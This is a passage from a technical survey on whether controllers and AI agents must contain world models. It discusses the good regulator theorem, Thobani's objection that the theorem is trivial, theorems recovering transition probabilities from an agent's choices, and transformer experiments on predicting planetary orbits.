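Their definition also allows trivial models. If a system consists of two parts that do not interact, each part counts as a model of the whole, even though its state gives no information about the other part. An example is a pair of clocks that can start at any combination of times.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the autonomy condition. Their agent has a state x, which determines its action. The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state from that reading. An observer chooses a set G of pairs (x, y) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of pairs that the system never leaves. The observer then ascribes to an agent in state x the belief

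ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

This is the set of environmental states that can accompany x in R.

Such beliefs must also change consistently. Suppose we work out how the environment would respond to the agent's action from each y in ψ(x), then discard the cases that would not produce the reading that arrived. The belief ascribed to the agent's new state must include every environmental state that remains. This holds because whenever (x, y) is in R, the next pair is too. The new belief may be less precise than the evidence would allow, which Virgo and colleagues call forgetting.

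The observer also ascribes a goal to the agent in each state x, which an environmental state y meets if (x, y) is in G. Since R lies inside G, every environmental state that the agent is said to consider possible meets the goal. The main theorem states that the agent is a good regulator, with the sets G and R, exactly when the ascribed beliefs are consistent, always imply that the goal is met, and are non-empty for at least one state of the agent.

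This theorem covers every regulator that meets the definition, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief the observer ascribes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with the interpretation of a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue. They suggest that the simple robots often cited as regulating without a model lie between these extremes.

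The environment in the interpretation can be any environment in which the agent would regulate successfully, even if it is not the real one. The table compares three environments that an observer could use for a discrete-time version of the earlier controller with oscillators at frequencies 1 and 2. The good states are those with zero error, R is as large as possible, and the controller is assumed to have settled with only frequency 1 excited.

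| Frequencies in the assumed environment | Disturbances for which the error can stay at zero | Ascribed belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | the present state of the component at frequency 1 |
| 1 and 2 | all | the same, and that the component at frequency 2 is zero |
| 1 and 3 (the real environment) | those without frequency 3 | the same as in the first row, and that the component at frequency 3 is zero |

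All three interpretations are consistent. In the last one, the controller "has a model" of the real environment, including frequency 3, although it has no oscillator at that frequency. The observer put frequency 3 into the interpretation. The middle column shows the controller's own limits, since the range of disturbances is smaller for the real environment than for the environment with frequencies 1 and 2. If the disturbance contained frequency 3, the system would leave R, and the ascribed belief that this component is zero would be false.

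### Thobani's objection

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have cited the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle as proof that a brain or robot needs an internal model. Some mean a model that can simulate the results of actions without performing them. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the theorems don't support this conclusion, because their definitions of "model" also apply to systems that use no model.

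One of Thobani's examples is a bicycle's suspension. The ground is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until the ground becomes level. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground and stops changing when the ground is level, so the conditions of Wonham's theorem hold. But the spring follows the ground only because the ground pushes on it, and it could not reproduce the terrain by itself.

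A stricter theorem could require that the environment have no effect on the controller during perfect regulation. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle rarely check this, and that even the stricter version would count a rock on a beach as modelling the waves. Suppose high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave throws the rock up the beach if it is high, or drags it to the seabed if it is low, and no later wave can move it. The rock is radioactive, so its remaining activity shows how many hours have passed. Its location and the number of hours together determine whether the current wave is high or low.

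| Location of the rock | Even hour | Odd hour |
|---|---|---|
| beach | high wave | low wave |
| seabed | low wave | high wave |

If we group the rock's states by the wave that accompanies them, the groups alternate in step with the waves without any further influence from the sea. Thobani shows that the same construction works for any system that contains a clock and a lasting record of the exosystem's initial state, provided the exosystem follows a fixed rule.

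Thobani doubts that a person could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and a list of the states in each group might be infinitely long. This is unconvincing for such simple waves, since the table gives a short rule for sorting the states. Thobani's stronger reason is that the rock does not use the match for anything, and if a person applied the rule, the person would be making the prediction.

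Thobani proposes that a system contains a model only if an agent uses the model's variables to predict variables in the target system and can use those predictions to succeed at a task. A model may need some ability to run without outside input, but Thobani doesn't require complete independence, which a controller with error feedback never has.

By this standard, the oscillator at frequency 1 does better than the rock. Its output cancels the disturbance, and changing its state would immediately cause an error. But the controller uses only the oscillator's present output and never calculates the future disturbance or compares possible actions, so it is debatable whether it "predicts" anything. The oscillator with the wrong frequency is at rest and contributes nothing to the success, so it does not count as a model of anything in that run.

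### A reply to the objection

Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which belongs to the same research programme, likewise treats describing a system as an agent as optional, and notes that there are generally many ways to do so. But Virgo and colleagues argue that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system's dynamics. In their view, an interpretation is less trivial the more closely the agent and its environment are "intertwined", though they don't yet offer a measure of this.

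It isn't enough for the ascribed beliefs to change with the agent's state. If R contains only the combinations in the table of waves, the beliefs ascribed to the rock change every hour and are always correct.

The reply becomes stronger if the observer must use the largest possible R. The belief ascribed to an agent in state x then excludes an environmental state only if its combination with x would eventually lead to failure. Suppose the rock's goal is to stay where the first wave left it. No later wave can move it, so the largest R contains every combination of rock and wave, and the ascribed beliefs contain no information about the waves. For the oscillator at frequency 1, even a small mismatch with the disturbance causes an error, so the beliefs are precise. Their precision reflects what the controller needs for success, which is close to Thobani's requirement.

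The choice of goal can still produce odd results. If the observer decides that the Aberystwyth clock's goal is to agree with the Brighton clock, only matching times count as good. The observer then attributes precise beliefs about Brighton to the Aberystwyth clock, although it does nothing to bring the agreement about. Requiring the agent's actions to affect whether it succeeds would exclude the clocks but not the oscillator, because the error returns if someone disconnects the oscillator from the plant. Harwood also wants the theorem to include the controller's actions explicitly.

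### Two separate doubts

One can doubt whether the structure inside a successful controller is a model at all, or how much of the world it covers, and settling one question does not settle the other.

Suppose an engineer replaces the two oscillators with a program that assumes frequencies 1 and 2, estimates their amplitudes, forecasts the disturbance and chooses the control signal from the forecast. The program succeeds by using predictions, so it meets Thobani's requirement. But if the disturbance contains only frequency 1, the program's error can still go to zero even though its second frequency is wrong. A controller with oscillators at frequencies 1 and 3 covers the whole exosystem, but someone who thinks a model must make forecasts could still deny that it contains a model.

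The trials with new signals described earlier test coverage. To test instead whether a controller uses a structure as a model, an experimenter can alter the structure and see how the control signal changes.

Rosas (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguishes two kinds of environment model by what they cover. An unrestricted model predicts what the agent would observe under any actions. A "support-restricted" model covers only the continuations that can occur when this particular agent interacts with this environment. In one example, the unrestricted model needs infinitely many states, but the restricted one needs only finitely many.

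## Do theorems about general agents close the gap?

A regulator has a single goal, to keep the error at zero. An agent that can reach many different goals has to get more right. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can infer from a sufficiently capable agent's choices how its environment responds to every action, to within a calculable error. But the theorem assumes that the agent is competent at goals that test all these responses. This requires far more than keeping the error at zero for the signals that happened to occur.

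### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed transition probability P, which depends on s, a and s′. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Their world model approximates all the transition probabilities, so it predicts what would happen under any actions. In Rosas's terms, it is an unrestricted model.

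The simplest goals are to take a certain action or reach a certain set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that no engineer is around.

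The agent follows a deterministic rule that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. For every composite goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

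To find one transition probability P, Richens and colleagues give the agent a choice of two bets. Both require it to return repeatedly to state s and take action a there, m times in all. The low bet succeeds if the environment moves to s′ at most k times, and the high bet succeeds if it does so more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets, so an observer only needs to see that action.

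The number of moves to s′ follows a binomial distribution, which the agent cannot influence. An optimal agent therefore picks whichever bet is more likely to succeed. The table shows its choices for m = 10 and P = 0.3.

| k | Chance that the low bet succeeds | Chance that the high bet succeeds | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | high |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | high |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | low |
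| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | low |

The agent switches at k = 3, so the estimate of P is 3/10. It would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.36, and ten trials cannot narrow this range. An imperfect agent may also pick the worse bet when the two are close, which makes the switching point less informative.

A bet with m trials has depth 2m + 1. In terms of the depth n, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

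|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at depth n = 101 and 0.0075 at n = 10,001. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail most of the time, the bound is about 0.022 at n = 10,001.

Rare transitions are harder to estimate from an agent's choices. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. In the corresponding bets with 50 trials, an optimal agent always chooses the low bet whether P is 0 or 0.01, so its choices do not distinguish these values. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that has limited depth or sometimes fails need not learn every rare transition.

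They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. But the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. The agents had learned from records of random actions, so they did not have to decide what to explore.

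### Agents that plan only one step ahead

The bound is infinite at n = 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no better method could fix this. If an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from its choices.

An agent of this kind needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. If two actions lead to s′ with equal probability, always taking the same one is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. Richens and colleagues conclude that a world model becomes necessary only when an agent pursues several sub-goals over several steps.

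### How much competence the theorem assumes

Ten trials have 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure, and each set of these patterns defines a different composite goal, so bets on a single transition provide about 2^1024 goals. As stated, the theorem requires the agent to be competent at all of them, and at every other goal up to the same depth.

The proof uses far fewer composite goals, about one per trial for each transition. But an environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so testing each with 50 trials still takes about 100,000 goals. Success on a single task, however long the task lasts, falls far short of this premise.

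Varying the goals plays a role similar to persistent excitation. Each choice between bets gives an inequality for one probability, just as each excited frequency gave an equation for an internal model's parameters. Wentworth's varied games constrain a regulator's memory in much the same way.

Persistent excitation is only an analogy for the variety of goals in the agent theorem. It describes a signal that actually occurs, whereas the theorem's premise describes how the agent would respond to every goal in the family, including goals that nobody ever sets. Excitation is also a separate condition from a controller's success, while the variety of goals is part of how the theorem defines an agent's success. Persistent excitation makes the estimates inside a controller converge, but the agent theorem shows only that an outsider could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. However,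 the agent theorem allows failures, whereas the argument from zero error to an internal model no longer holds if the error is small but not zero.

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes environments like those in earlier examples, where no action could excite a missing mode. Suppose a pump is off and the agent cannot switch it on. The agent then cannot reach any state in which the pump runs, so the theorem does not apply to the whole environment. If we apply it only to the states the agent can reach, it gives an accurate model of a world in which the pump is always off.

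### What kind of model the choices reveal

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's policy. The theorem does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, similarly does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

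We also can't tell from the recovered numbers alone whether they are correct. Suppose an agent plans well but with a wrong model, in which P is 0.6 instead of 0.3. It chooses the bets that would be best if P were 0.6, so the method returns about 0.6. Richens and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case, in which the method recovers the agent's model if the agent is competent by the standards of that model. We can therefore trust the estimate as a description of the real environment only if we have already established that the agent succeeds there.

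The observer also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. *Math for AI safety* points out that many combinations of goal and model produce the same behaviour, so an observer cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

Correct transition probabilities also do not determine everything about the environment. If a state consists of two variables that change together, the probabilities generally do not show which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing this, though it might need to know it to cope with a change in the environment.

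### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random if δ is less than ½. Without this limit, an agent could qualify by tossing a coin to choose between the low bet and the high bet. It would succeed half the time whatever P is, which is always at least half the best achievable rate. Its choices would therefore reveal nothing about P.

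Below the limit, an agent must favour the better bet when the difference is large enough, so an observer who knows its choice probabilities can still find the switching point. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

The theorem also allows the agent to see only partial or ambiguous observations of the state, and it holds even if every state looks the same. After choosing a bet, the agent can act at random, because it will eventually try action a in state s often enough to settle the bet. It needs to know P only for that first choice. Cifuentes notes that this strategy is optimal because the goals have no time limit, and that the result might fail if delays were penalized.

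The result also requires goals that refer to the hidden states, so an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in that case. Regulation is closer to that case, since a regulator has to control a measured error.

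Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals. The original bets combine a huge number of possible patterns, but bets on two patterns are enough. In the simplest bet, the agent chooses between betting on one success on the next trial and betting on s failures in a row. If P = 0.3, a single success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). An optimal agent therefore changes its choice between s = 3 and s = 4, which shows that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

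This range is narrower than the one from ten trials, although the bets are shorter. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, and the number of goals in the premise grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially. The number of goals is still very large, and imperfect agents must again have δ below ½.

### Certifying only part of a world model

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why considering deeper goals may not make the model as accurate as we like for real agents, although the original bound suggests it can. The result covers deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any δ below 1 it falls short by more than δ on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that achieves 99% of the best success rate on one step achieves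 only about half of it when it must repeat the step 69 times.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify each transition separately, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. Their bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.037 at n = 101, half the original bound. But it is still 0.031 at n = 10,001, because the last term does not depend on n. The method works better for agents that almost never fail at short tasks than for agents that sometimes fail at long ones.

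Lu and colleagues prove that, for transitions without a certificate, a model can fit the agent's behaviour and still differ substantially from the real environment. Adaptive control has a similar result for modes that are not excited. Their certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks that it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned something the tester already knows, not certify a model of an unknown environment.

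In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) restrict the model to actions that produce their intended results. They call a combination of state and action an affordance if the outcome matches the agent's intent closely enough. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room.

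Their theorem covers agents that plan well using their affordances. On a randomly drawn task of depth n, the chance that the agent's probability of success falls more than ζ short of the best achievable must be below δ. If this holds, the agent's policy encodes a model of the affordances. For n = 101 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives a chance of at most 1.4% that an estimated probability is wrong by 0.155 or more.

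The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a model of the remaining actions, so the agent may be unable to predict what would happen if it reached for a block across the room. The theorem also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is a strong assumption, because an agent with one wrong belief would tend to fail at all the tasks that depend on that belief.

Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions. In a task with three blocks, a search that considered every action found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. A search limited to affordances needed an average of 2.75 simulations over four runs. This shows that a partial model can make planning more efficient, but it doesn't test the theorem, because nobody recovered a model from the robot's choices.

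Two other papers change what the observer measures. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance on a family of prediction tasks instead of competence at every goal. The agent's memory must then separate situations that require different predictions, provided that clear-cut tests of the difference carry enough weight in the average. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) uses Q-values, an agent's estimates of how useful each action is for a goal. Its method recovered accurate models in several environments, even with sets of goals well outside its theoretical guarantees. It does not cover agents that observe only part of their environment.

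### A network that predicts orbits

These theorems don't cover a network trained on one kind of prediction, and an experiment shows how much such a network can leave out. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. Each coordinate of a planet's position was given as one of 7,000 numbered bins.

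The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network had learned Newton's law. Under that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the correct force and had it predict the force elsewhere. A program searched for a formula that fitted the predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found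 Newton's law every time.

The data might explain part of the failure, but they cannot explain all of it. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network can predict the orbit without using that mass, even though the force depends on it. In this respect the mass resembles a mode that never affects the error. But when Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses influence the motion, they again found a wrong law, proportional to m₁/exp(r).

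The researchers saw a similar pattern in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a network often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with orbits largely to the network's design. Dividing space into bins hides which bins are close together, and the original network had recovered this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each network was given. They tested how accurately they could calculate physical quantities from the networks' internal activity using simple linear formulas.

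| Past positions visible | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost exactly, as in Newton's account of motion, whereas with 100 it represented the ellipse along which the planet moves, as in Kepler's. The network with 100 positions made better predictions despite representing the force less well, so choosing by predictive accuracy alone would have meant picking the wrong candidate for a model of gravity.

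The reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, but its test was easier because all the orbits had the same strength of gravity. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network did not have to learn the role of mass. Reading a quantity from a network's activity also does not prove that the network uses it. This is partly why Vafa and colleagues had tested how their network extended a few examples to new cases.

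Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the orbits of five simulated planets, with the force at ten of the 450 points on each orbit. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. But the test was small, the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and newer models have replaced all three, so it is not evidence about current systems.

An ellipse and a force law can predict the orbit of a single planet around its sun equally well. Their predictions would differ if a second heavy body came close enough to pull the planet off its ellipse. The simulations in both papers left out such encounters, so accurate predictions on their data could not show which of the two a network had learned.
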